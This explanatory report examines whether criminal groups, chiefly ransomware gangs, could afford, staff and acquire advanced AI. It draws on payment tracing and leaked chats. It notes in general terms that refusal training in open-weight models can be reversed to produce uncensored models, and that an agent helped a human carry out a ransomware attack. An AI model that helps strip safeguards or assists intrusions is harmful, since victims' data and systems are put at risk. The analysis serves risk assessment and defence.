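# Can criminal organizations build or acquire advanced AI?

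## What does it mean for a criminal group to have advanced AI?

Profit-seeking criminals use AI models for much the same work as legitimate firms do: writing, coding, sorting data and, increasingly, carrying out tasks on a computer. How much harm this can do depends partly on which models they can get and on what terms. The main case is ransomware groups, which encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. eucrim's *IOCTA 2026*, a summary of the yearly internet crime assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

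### A ransomware attack, from break-in to payment

Most ransomware attackers gain access to networks in bulk and then pick out the profitable ones, a practice described in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. They scan the internet for devices with outdated software, try common passwords, or buy passwords, typically for under $100, that malware has stolen from people's browsers.

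An access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others, often does the sorting. The broker checks that a login works and that it opens a company's network rather than a home computer, then finds out roughly how many machines are on the network. The broker also estimates the company's worth from business records, then sells the access for thousands of dollars.

The buyer is typically an affiliate, an attacker who uses a ransomware service to extort victims and keeps most of the payment. The affiliate spreads through the victim's network, largely with tools that system administrators and security testers also use, and copies out data. The affiliate then runs the ransomware, which encrypts files and usually deletes local backups. Many organisations don't notice the intrusion until this point. The affiliate then demands payment, often with a short deadline and a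 threat to publish the stolen data on a leak site. Some attackers now skip the encryption. A logistics firm will pay to get its systems back, but a hospital or a law firm may pay to keep its records private. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which laundering services split up and pass through several exchanges before anyone spends it.

In ransomware-as-a-service, affiliates work with an operator, the core team or person who runs the service and takes a cut of each payment. The operator supplies the software, a web portal that produces a fresh copy for each attack, the leak site, and usually a channel for negotiating. EMPHASIS's *Inside a ransomware attack*, which comes from a university research project and draws on more than 4,000 attacks between 2012 and 2021, says operators share the proceeds because they run less risk of arrest when affiliates launch the attacks. An operator may not immediately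 know which affiliate is behind an attack. When an affiliate of the LockBit service attacked Royal Mail, the NCSC recounts, LockBit denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate had done it.

Other groups keep the work in-house. Conti, which collapsed in 2022, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. Small groups buy the code cheaply, and one seller listed the source code of the Dharma strain for as little as $2,000. The division of labour means that one participant can obtain an AI capability and rent it to the rest. Ransomware services have started to do this, and eucrim lists AI tools among the extras they now offer to attract affiliates.

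### How models are made and run

Developers train a model to have abilities rather than writing them in by hand. They feed very large amounts of text, images or other data to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights, and anyone who has them can run and change the model.

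Most of the expense of building advanced AI comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses very large amounts of data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular purpose. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that adapts an existing model to specific work. Developers also use this later stage to train models to refuse harmful requests.

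Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it, and every run uses computing power. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's controls, that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 account for the security company Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack that a person and an agent carried out together.

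Models learn to refuse requests during training, so this behavior is stored in their weights. Other safeguards, such as input and output filters, misuse monitoring and user bans, operate outside the model and work only while the developer controls access to the weights. They apply to closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or a licensed host, although they are imperfect and some users still get harmful answers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and so avoid these safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. An open-weight model altered so that it rarely refuses requests is called an uncensored model.

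### Four routes to a model

A criminal group could train a model itself, steal or copy somebody else's, download an open-weight model and modify it, or use a service that another party runs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For earlier systems, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training also requires specialists, large and carefully filtered datasets, and many chips. Whether a group bought or rented the chips, it would have to hide its identity and purpose from large suppliers for months.

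A group that steals a frontier model, one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, pays for a break-in instead of for training. The thieves need experienced intruders or a cooperative insider, and they have to get the model's weights, which fill terabytes of storage, out of the company without anyone stopping them. According to RAND, they then need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run the model. They may be able to work out the architecture, which is the layout of the network, from the weights. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

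A less conspicuous method is distillation, in which a group could copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. The group must already have a weaker model to train, someone who knows how to train it, and enough access to the stronger model to collect its outputs, preferably without the developer noticing.

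The weights of an open-weight model are usually free, so a group that uses one spends its money mainly on machines. It also needs someone who can set the model up and perhaps fine-tune it. Fine-tuning need not require a data centre. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) mentions a light form of retraining that runs on consumer-grade hardware. AISI estimated the cost of running one long simulated attack on a company network at $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those estimates use the prices of the developers' own hosted services. A group that wants privacy has to provide its own machines instead, but then the developer cannot see how it uses the model.

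Using a service requires the least money, skill and equipment, but the most concealment. A group with an ordinary paid account can use a frontier model without owning any chips. But the developer can see the traffic and close the account, so the group must hide who it is or what it is doing. A group can also buy from other criminals. The Vietnam Investment Review's summary of the international safety report mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools, which lower the skill an attack requires. The buyer has to trust the seller and gets only the model the seller was able to obtain.

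### Use, control and improvement

"Acquire" can mean several things here, and people often conflate them. A fraudster with a chatbot subscription can make some use of a frontier model, but only until the developer bans the account, tightens a filter or withdraws the model.

Private control means that the model's weights are on machines the group controls. Outsiders then cannot monitor the model, update its safeguards or take it back. This makes the group much more secure, but it does not improve the model.

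To keep up with newer models, the group would need to be able to improve its model as well as run it. Fine-tuning can fit a model to a task or strip out its refusals, but raising its general ability takes the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these algorithmic insights. They are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, and only some can be recovered from a model's weights. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A gang that stole only a frontier model would therefore have a very good model that soon fell behind newer ones.

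A criminal group that reaches a model through a service can use it but doesn't control it. A group that downloads or steals a model also controls it, and one that distills a model controls a partial copy. Only a group that could train a competitive model would be likely to know how to keep improving it. Criminals may not need that expertise, or even control. Access through a service is enough for drafting phishing emails, but someone planning a long intrusion might reasonably prefer an older model under private control, because the developer of a service could notice the intrusion and cut off access partway through.

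### What counts as advanced

A fixed standard for "advanced" AI becomes outdated within months. In February 2026, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 was among the best in the world. GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well on AISI's tests of specific hacking skills. If someone in February had defined an advanced model as one that matched Opus 4.6 on those tests, anyone with an internet connection could have had one by the summer.

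Distance from the frontier is a better measure. It is the number of months between the release of the best model a group can get and the release of the frontier model that scored about the same. The leading open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind, according to results from AISI and *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

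Measuring the lag in months is imperfect because the result depends on the test. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks but by almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A month also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023, so a group four months behind in July was missing much more ability than a group four months behind in March. The lag also doesn't measure danger directly, since a model that is a year out of date may still write effective threatening letters.

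### Between amateurs and states

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce a 2024 RAND scale that sorts attackers by the resources they can commit to a single operation. The scale's figures are rough upper bounds.

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
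| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| Top cyber-capable institutions, highest-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The best-known ransomware groups belong in the middle row. Many affiliates, and certainly the people who buy $2,000 source code, belong in the rows above it. But the scale measures the ability to break into systems, not skill with AI. The NCSC distinguished between the two in January 2024. It put organised cybercrime groups in a middle tier with capable states and companies that sell to states, and described that tier as skilled in cyber operations but somewhat short of resources. It described only the most capable states, in the tier above, as highly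 skilled in AI as well. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that only those states would soon be able to exploit AI fully in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models.

Ransomware groups usually lack a state's resources. Some of the prominent Russian-language groups have links with the Russian state, but Britain's National Crime Agency thinks it highly likely that in most cases the state does no more than tolerate them.

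Outsiders also know more about them than about any other criminals. Analysts learned from Conti's leaked internal chats that its leader had apparently left in early 2022 with most of the wage money, and the National Crime Agency linked that person to a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $95 million. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from a London think tank, notes that members of Black Basta, whose chats also leaked, discussed using ChatGPT for phishing and for fixing faulty tools. Police seizures have revealed more. When British police disrupted LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid. The Brussels Times' *Global crackdown targets ransomware supply chain* reports that an international operation took down some 300 servers over four days in May 2025.

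All this evidence is biased towards groups that fell out among themselves or attracted the police. Leak sites leave out the victims who paid. The money is also getting harder to trace as laundering services move funds across several blockchains, the subject of a notice carried by FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the American bank-deposit insurer. Criminal forums give a wider view, but Hughes and colleagues, who drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years, studied the everyday underground rather than serious organised crime. A disciplined group that kept its AI work to itself could easily be missing from both the forums and the other evidence.

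## How much money can ransomware groups spend?

Ransomware groups received more than $820 million in 2025, $892 million in 2024 and about $1.23 billion in 2023, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). Since a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the combined income of all ransomware groups would pay for only a few training runs a year.

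Chainalysis will probably raise its estimate for 2025. It first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million, then raised that figure by nearly 10% over the next year as it linked more payments to known groups. It expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. It also raised its estimates for earlier years. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* gives Chainalysis's first, lower estimate for 2023 and mentions a 24% upward revision for 2022. The apparent 8% fall from 2024 to 2025 may therefore disappear, but the fall since 2023 is probably real.

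### How the tracing works

Victims mostly pay in Bitcoin, which has a public ledger that shows the amount and time of every transfer between addresses, but not who owns the addresses. Tracing companies start with an address they can tie to a group, for example from a ransom demand that a victim shared. They then look for other addresses that the same people seem to control, for instance because they send money to the same account at an exchange. Chainalysis also uses laundering habits to tell groups apart and to follow attackers who work with several ransomware services.

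Without that starting address, a ransom looks like any other transfer, so a victim who pays quickly and tells nobody may never appear in the total. The Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which leaked in 2026, identified several organisations that had paid to keep an incident secret, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly review by a company that helps victims respond to extortion. Privacy coins such as Monero are also much harder to trace, although *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that ransoms were still paid mostly in Bitcoin.

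The $820 million is best read as a minimum, partly because ransoms aren't an operator's only possible income. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace points out in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* that a ransomware service can charge affiliates a subscription and make money even if no victim pays. A commentator for Thomson Reuters has also complained that published totals for cryptocurrency crime overall were smaller than anyone could reasonably expect.

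The tracing companies' estimate is probably not far too low, because a count made with a different method is fairly close. American financial institutions report suspected ransom payments to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury. These reports totaled $734 million for 2024, a third less than the year before, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). The two counts cover different payments, and both could miss the same secret ones. But if the true total were, say, ten times higher, both the banks and the tracing companies would have to be missing nearly all of it.

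### More victims, fewer payers

The number of victims that groups claimed on their leak sites rose by 50% in 2025, but total payments didn't rise. Chainalysis puts the share of victims who paid at 28%, potentially the lowest ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024.

A fall from 64% to 28% in one year is suspiciously steep, and bad data may explain some of it. Arete, a company that responds to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' leak sites. These false entries count as victims who didn't pay, which lowers the measured payment rate.

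But companies that work directly with victims also see low payment rates. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that just under 21% of the security company GuidePoint's clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, down from 50% a year earlier. The sample was only 29 clients, of whom about six paid, but Coveware also found that nearly 80% of incidents that quarter ended without a payment.

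Ransomware victims who do pay are paying more. The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Coveware reports a median of $400,000 for the third quarter of 2026, and an average of just over $1 million. Coveware's figures are probably higher because a small business that pays $10,000 is unlikely to hire a specialist response firm like Coveware first.

Nobody has a full-year total for 2026 yet. The security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims in the third quarter. Payment rates are still near their lowest, so the number of attacks alone gives little reason to expect income to return to its 2023 level, but a few very large ransoms could bring it back there.

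### From the total to one group's budget

An operator keeps only part of each ransom. Affiliates usually take 70 to 80%, and The Gentlemen, one of the busiest services of 2026, offered them 90%. Offering a larger share attracts affiliates from rival services but leaves the operator less to spend, including on AI.

If one service accounted for 10% of all victims and payments were spread evenly among them, its attacks would have brought in about $82 million in 2025.

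| Affiliates' share | Affiliates receive | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $57 million | $25 million |
| 80% | $66 million | $16 million |
| 90% | $74 million | $8 million |

The operator then has to pay launderers, developers and hosting bills, and presumably wants to keep a large profit. The affiliates together have more money, but it is split among many people, some of whom work with several services at once. They have no obvious reason to pool it for a research project.

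A tenth of the market is also a large share for one group now. In Coveware's cases for the third quarter of 2026, The Gentlemen had the largest share of any named group, at 6%. On the same assumptions, a 6% share would mean about $49 million in ransoms, of which an operator taking a 10% cut would keep about $5 million. Chainalysis mentions counts of as many as 85 active extortion groups. If 85 groups had divided the 2025 total equally, each would have received less than $10 million before paying its affiliates.

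Access to victims' networks has become cheap. Access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware groups took. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the cybercrime prevention company Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Access with full control of a large company's network still costs much more.

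### Why counting victims can mislead

The weak point in the worked example is the assumption that a group's income is proportional to its number of victims, because ransoms vary enormously in size. The tracing company Elliptic and the insurer Corvus linked at least $107 million in payments from more than 90 victims to Black Basta between early 2022 and late 2023. The average payment was well over $1 million, about 20 times the 2025 median. A group with a short victim list could therefore still have a large income.

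Cl0p, a group known for stealing data from hundreds of organisations at once, buys a zero-day exploit (a way to use a software flaw that the maker hasn't yet fixed) and steals whatever data it can before anyone notices. Its first such campaign, in 2021, hit more than 100 organisations, and about a quarter of them paid. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars, using an exploit reportedly worth a few hundred thousand. Its fifth campaign, in late 2025, again had a very long list of victims, but companies had become much less willing to pay for a promise to delete stolen data.

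Cl0p's purchase also gives some idea of how a ransomware group invests. The group spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on technology that could pay for itself within one campaign. A training run would cost about a thousand times as much and might produce nothing useful.

The largest groups of the past had more money to spend. Analysts traced at least $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021. Because Conti paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission, its leaders probably controlled more of that money than the operator of a modern ransomware service would. A few people in this business may also have saved enough over the years to finance a much larger project than their group's annual budget would allow, if they chose to do that instead of retiring.

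### Criminals with more money

Ransomware is a fairly small part of organised crime online. Scam operations in Southeast Asia take nearly $10 billion a year from Americans alone, according to an estimate cited by the US Justice Department. That is about 12 times the traced income of all ransomware groups worldwide. Workers in these operations often run fake romances and investment schemes from guarded compounds. The department's task force froze or seized more than $580 million from such scams in about three months. A loss that size would devastate a ransomware group, but it is modest for the scam industry.

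Professional launderers handle even larger sums. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, out of more than $82 billion laundered in total. An advisory from the US Senate Banking Committee cites an estimate of over $100 billion for the same networks from TRM Labs, a tracing company. The two estimates evidently differ in what they include. Most of the money belongs to the launderers' customers. If the networks kept, say, 5% of the lower figure, they would earn about $800 million, roughly as much as all ransomware groups combined.

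The biggest cryptocurrency thieves work for the North Korean government. They stole about $2 billion in 2025, some 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year, according to Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*. On 29 October 2026 they stole $6.4 billion in a single evening. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how the thieves emptied wallets belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and attributes the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the same group, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

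That one theft was worth nearly eight times the ransomware total for 2025. North Korea has state protection and spends stolen money on its weapons programme, so the theft is weak evidence of what criminals can afford. But the stolen assets were in an exchange's wallets, and a criminal group with the same skill could in principle steal a similar sum. Such a group, or one of the largest scam syndicates, might be able to afford a training run, though it would still have difficulty spending the money without losing it.

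### Turning cryptocurrency into chips and staff

The Binance theft shows one reason criminals can't spend everything they steal. Part of the money was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar that the issuing companies can freeze in any wallet. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The thieves had been hurriedly swapping stablecoins for Ether, which nobody can freeze in this way. They traded $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in Ether, losing about an eighth of the value in under 20 minutes.

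*US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that American authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion by 12 November. Getting money back is slower. *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes the $28 million recovered in early December as the first major recovery. About $2.4 billion was in Bitcoin and Ether, which no issuer can freeze.

Ransomware groups are less exposed to this kind of freeze because victims mostly pay them in Bitcoin. They can hold Bitcoin for years, but few large suppliers accept it from strangers, so they eventually have to change it into ordinary money. Exchanges that follow the law check where deposits came from, and they can flag ransom payments using the same public ledger that analysts use to add them up. Launderers get around these checks for a fee. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers,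 told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately passes what it steals to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so that the launderers bear the risk of a freeze. Thieves can therefore end up with much less to spend than the headline total.

Sanctions also make ransom money harder to spend. American companies may not do business with a person on the US sanctions list, and many foreign companies refuse to as well because they need American banks or customers. A sanctioned ransomware boss who wanted thousands of AI chips would need a front company with a plausible business, a bank account and an explanation for where tens of millions of dollars had come from. The company would have to keep up the pretence while paying for power and repairs. Investigators who found the data centre could seize the chips, which are harder to hide than a cryptocurrency wallet because the wallet's owner can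 memorise the string of characters that controls it.

Salaries are easier to pay, up to a point, because criminal groups already pay developers and negotiators in cryptocurrency. But someone able to train a leading model can earn a large, legal income elsewhere, and would want much more money to accept the risk of prison and wages that are hard to declare.

Criminals can sometimes get around these barriers, especially with a state's help. The volume of state-driven sanctions evasion through cryptocurrency rose by 694% in 2025, with Russia and Iran prominent, according to Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026). The US Justice Department has charged Sim, a North Korean representative under US sanctions, with conspiring with cryptocurrency traders to use stolen funds to buy goods for North Korea. If brokers can buy ordinary goods this way, they can presumably buy some chips. Buying enough for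 a large training run from the few companies that supply them would be much more conspicuous.

Small purchases avoid most of these problems. Bulletproof hosts, which rent out servers and ignore complaints about crime, take cryptocurrency and serve almost anyone who pays. Governments sanctioned several of them in 2025, including Aeza Group and Zservers, but Chainalysis still saw payments flowing through this kind of infrastructure. Using AI also takes far less money than building it. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a thousand attempts would cost $46,000, or about 0.6% of the $8 million that the operator in the worked example receives.

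## How are ransomware groups staffed and organised?

A ransomware group that could afford an AI project would also need people to run it and a way to keep them together. Most of what outsiders know about the people in ransomware groups comes from three leaks of internal chats: Conti's in February 2022, Black Basta's in February 2025 and The Gentlemen's in May 2026. Conti had up to 100 people on its payroll, whereas The Gentlemen seem to depend on one administrator and a changing set of partners. Researchers who studied the chats haven't reported a machine-learning specialist in any of the three groups.

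### What leaked and what is missing

| Group | Period covered | Messages | Main known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | June 2020 to March 2022 | 168,740 | No records for over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21 |
| Black Basta | September 2023 to September 2024 | 196,045 | Several core members go silent in June 2024 |
| The Gentlemen | November 2025 to April 2026 | 3,366 | Whole channels appear to be missing |

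The Conti chats cover the longest period. A Twitter account, reportedly run by a Ukrainian security researcher, published them two days after Conti declared its support for the Russian government. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, counted 450 accounts, though one person could have several. They found that a short stretch of the record is enough to identify the busiest members, but minor members kept turning up throughout. The managers' roles are therefore much clearer than the total headcount. Members also encrypted some conversations, and some shared offices, so a small team working in one room might leave almost no trace in the chats.

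Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025) treats most of the Black Basta data as genuine but doesn't rule out tampering. Some core members stopped posting in June 2024 without any sign of a quarrel. The group may have dismissed them or moved them to another channel, or the data may be incomplete.

The Gentlemen's leak is much smaller. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts nine usernames in 22 chat rooms and confirms 66 victims, about 16% of the more than 400 the group had claimed. One administrator, zeta88, sent more than half of the messages. The leak may overstate that share, because zeta88 was in 18 of the 22 rooms, and rooms where other members talked among themselves may not have leaked.

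Researchers disagree about what this leak contains. Ransom-ISAC lists the channels for tools and for choosing targets as missing, but Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes them as included. The two teams may have had different copies. Check Point Research obtained 44.4 MB, while a screenshot from the seller showed about 16 GB, so most of the data may still be private. LevelBlue cautioned in *A Closer Look at The Gentlemen’s Alleged Leak* that nobody had confirmed where the data for sale came from, but the administrator had already admitted on a forum that intruders had accessed part of the chat server.

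### Conti's payroll

Conti worked much like a medium-sized software company. A manager known as Mango reported 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a cybercrime news site. Fokker and Tologonov (2022), of the security company Trellix, put the payroll at 100 people. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one of Mango's budgets, which lists 81 people and $146,294 a month in wages, or about $1,800 each. Of these, 52 were in the main team and 16 were reverse engineers, who take software apart to learn how it works. There was also a research team of six.

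Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) describes other departments that hired staff, ran servers, broke into networks and negotiated with victims. Much of the work was routine. Testers checked the malware against antivirus programs about every four hours, because Microsoft updated its built-in antivirus that often. Negotiators earned 0.5 to 1% of each ransom. Coders received a salary, and managers could fine them for poor work. The fines paid for an employee-of-the-month bonus worth half a month's salary.

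Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 on criminal forums, commenters complained that it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango told the group's leader that some coders earned $5,000 to $10,000. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that members had given for their wages, over seven times what Mango's budget would total over 20 months. Other teams probably account for part of the difference, but senior members also earned far more than most employees. One of them, Tramp, received about $1.2 million.

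Conti was also disorganised. Several times a week, someone wrote to ask for money for overdue server bills or similar costs, and KrebsOnSecurity found that the group repeatedly lost control of infected computers through simple oversights. Low-level staff burned out and left, so the group had to recruit constantly. An AI training run lasting months would need steadier management.

### From employees to partners

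Tramp's team left Conti and founded Black Basta in April 2022. The new group kept some employees, who worked in at least two offices, probably in or near Moscow. Tramp visited the offices and supervised the staff so closely that some asked permission to leave their computers for a few minutes. Black Basta also relied on experienced affiliates who worked online, with their own teams and tools. Many knew Tramp from earlier criminal operations.

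The ransomware group The Gentlemen began as ArmCorp, a team of affiliates working for the ransomware service Qilin. Group-IB, a security company, estimates that the group has about 20 members. The administrator writes the ransomware, runs the affiliates' web portal, handles payments, and assigns targets to groups of two or three people. The administrator apparently carries out attacks too. Check Point Research examined ransomware from 29 attacks and found eight contact IDs, including the administrator's, which appeared in four of the attacks.

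KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) finds no rigid hierarchy among The Gentlemen's other members. Affiliates often work together and split their 90% share of the ransom, and one seems to have a small team. The group is busiest on Sundays, whereas Conti's employees had a five-day week.

The change probably happened partly because a large staff is hard to hide. After Conti's chats leaked, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about its members. In February 2023, the United States and Britain sanctioned seven people linked to Conti and Trickbot, a related malware operation. Recorded Future (2025), an intelligence company, reports that Russian criminal groups have been decentralising to avoid the authorities, and that state control and mistrust are fracturing the Russian underground.

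Operators probably also use affiliates because of cost. They have to pay employees every month but owe an affiliate nothing until a victim pays, which makes affiliates more attractive when most victims refuse.

Skilled attackers also have less reason to want an employer. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* follows one affiliate through LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen over about three years. The affiliate kept using the same licensed copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, and investigators can recognise each licence by its identifier. An affiliate who can move this easily has little reason to spend a year on one operator's research project.

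Three groups are a small sample, and the change was gradual. Even Conti used some affiliates. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that received Conti ransoms and found that the money from 17 of them went immediately to two wallets in exact percentages, most often with 20% going to Conti.

### How groups hire

Conti found many of its employees on ordinary Russian job sites. To find coders, it bought illicit access to the database of the recruitment site headhunter.ru and emailed candidates directly. Recruiters removed names from CVs to hide candidates' identities from their future bosses. Conti also paid employees for referrals. Its predecessor, Trickbot, tested programmers before letting them into its chat server.

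Some recruits didn't know they were joining a criminal group. A manager told one developer, who had probably written the software behind Trickbot, that the software was for analysing advertisements. Stern, Conti's leader, said in the chats that a coder might work on one module for a long time before realising what it was for. Conti would then offer the coder a raise, and Stern thought most people stayed.

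Other groups have recruited through front companies. According to American prosecutors, FIN7, a group known for stealing payment-card data, hired hackers through a sham security company called Combi Security. Gray and colleagues found no sign that Conti did this. A front company would be useful for hiring AI engineers, who could do a lot of legitimate-looking work before they had reason to suspect anything.

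On criminal forums, ransomware groups and potential recruits each need some proof that the other is serious. REvil deposited $1 million in bitcoin with a forum as a publicity stunt and then advertised for recruits. Conti's recruiters copied the contact details of people who replied to REvil's advert and offered them jobs with Conti instead. LockBit ran a cheap entry tier that cost $777 to join, which *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes as a way of scouting for new affiliates. The Gentlemen kept newcomers on an older chat server, away from trusted members.

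Vetting can also be very light. The security company Kaspersky studied 2,225 job-related posts on criminal forums and found that offers often arrived within 48 hours, without a formal interview, according to Khaleej Times' *AI layoffs drive technology workers to dark web jobs*.

Recruits don't always need to be experts when they start. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the person who now runs the ransomware service The Gentlemen joined a months-long course on standard hacking tools in June 2020 and struggled to use them. By spring 2026, The Gentlemen had claimed more victims that year than any other ransomware service except Qilin.

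### Have they hired machine-learning specialists?

There is no clear public evidence that a known ransomware group has hired a machine-learning specialist. The closest evidence is a job advert posted in April 2025 on Exploit, a Russian-language criminal forum. The advertiser, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Hacker help wanted* (2025), wanted someone to set up, train and integrate AI for breaking into networks. Candidates needed experience with TensorFlow, PyTorch or similar model-building software, as well as with Linux servers and basic hacking tools. Nobody has publicly tied the advertiser to a particular group or shown that anyone got the job.

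The post was part of a wider increase in demand for AI skills. ReliaQuest's *Cybercrime Is Hiring*, which analysed hundreds of job posts from January 2023 to July 2025, found criminals recruiting AI experts from the third quarter of 2024 onwards. But the skill most in demand was deceiving people in English, for example by calling a company's help desk. Sophos' *AI in the underground* noted more advertisements for AI specialists in 2026, including several for prompt engineers, who write instructions for existing models and don't need to be able to train one.

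Conti advertised for C++ programmers, web developers, Windows administrators, data analysts and people who could break into networks. Someone with these skills could run a downloaded model on a rented server. A programmer who had also used PyTorch could probably fine-tune one, since the methods and much of the software are public. So the April 2025 advertisement describes roughly the person a group would need to adapt a model.

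Pretraining a competitive model takes a different kind of team. Its members have to keep thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, collect and filter the data, and run many smaller experiments to find out which design choices will still work at full scale. Reverse engineering and malware coding don't teach these skills, though people in those jobs might learn some of them. Black Basta had trouble filling ordinary programming jobs, according to Flare, so it would presumably have found people with these skills even harder to recruit.

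The lack of evidence that ransomware groups recruited AI specialists doesn't mean much for some of this period. Conti's chats end about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, when a ransomware group had little reason to want a language-model specialist. The Gentlemen's chats are more relevant because members discussed using AI, but those chats are the least complete. A group with a serious AI project might recruit privately rather than advertise.

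The shortage might not last either. ReliaQuest found a clear shortage in 2023 of people who could attack hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Criminals learned the skill, and it soon became standard. The same could happen with fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers from legitimate work into cybercrime. That could supply plenty of competent programmers, but the few people who have trained frontier models probably have better options.

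### Why distrust limits long projects

On several occasions, Conti had to fire many employees after breaches of its own security. One applicant broke into its chat server to ask Stern for a job. In February 2026, three months before The Gentlemen's chats leaked, zeta88 wrote that if there were "rats" on board again, the group would move its server and remove the rat. The group later blamed the leak on a break-in at the company that hosted its server, which could happen even if every member were loyal.

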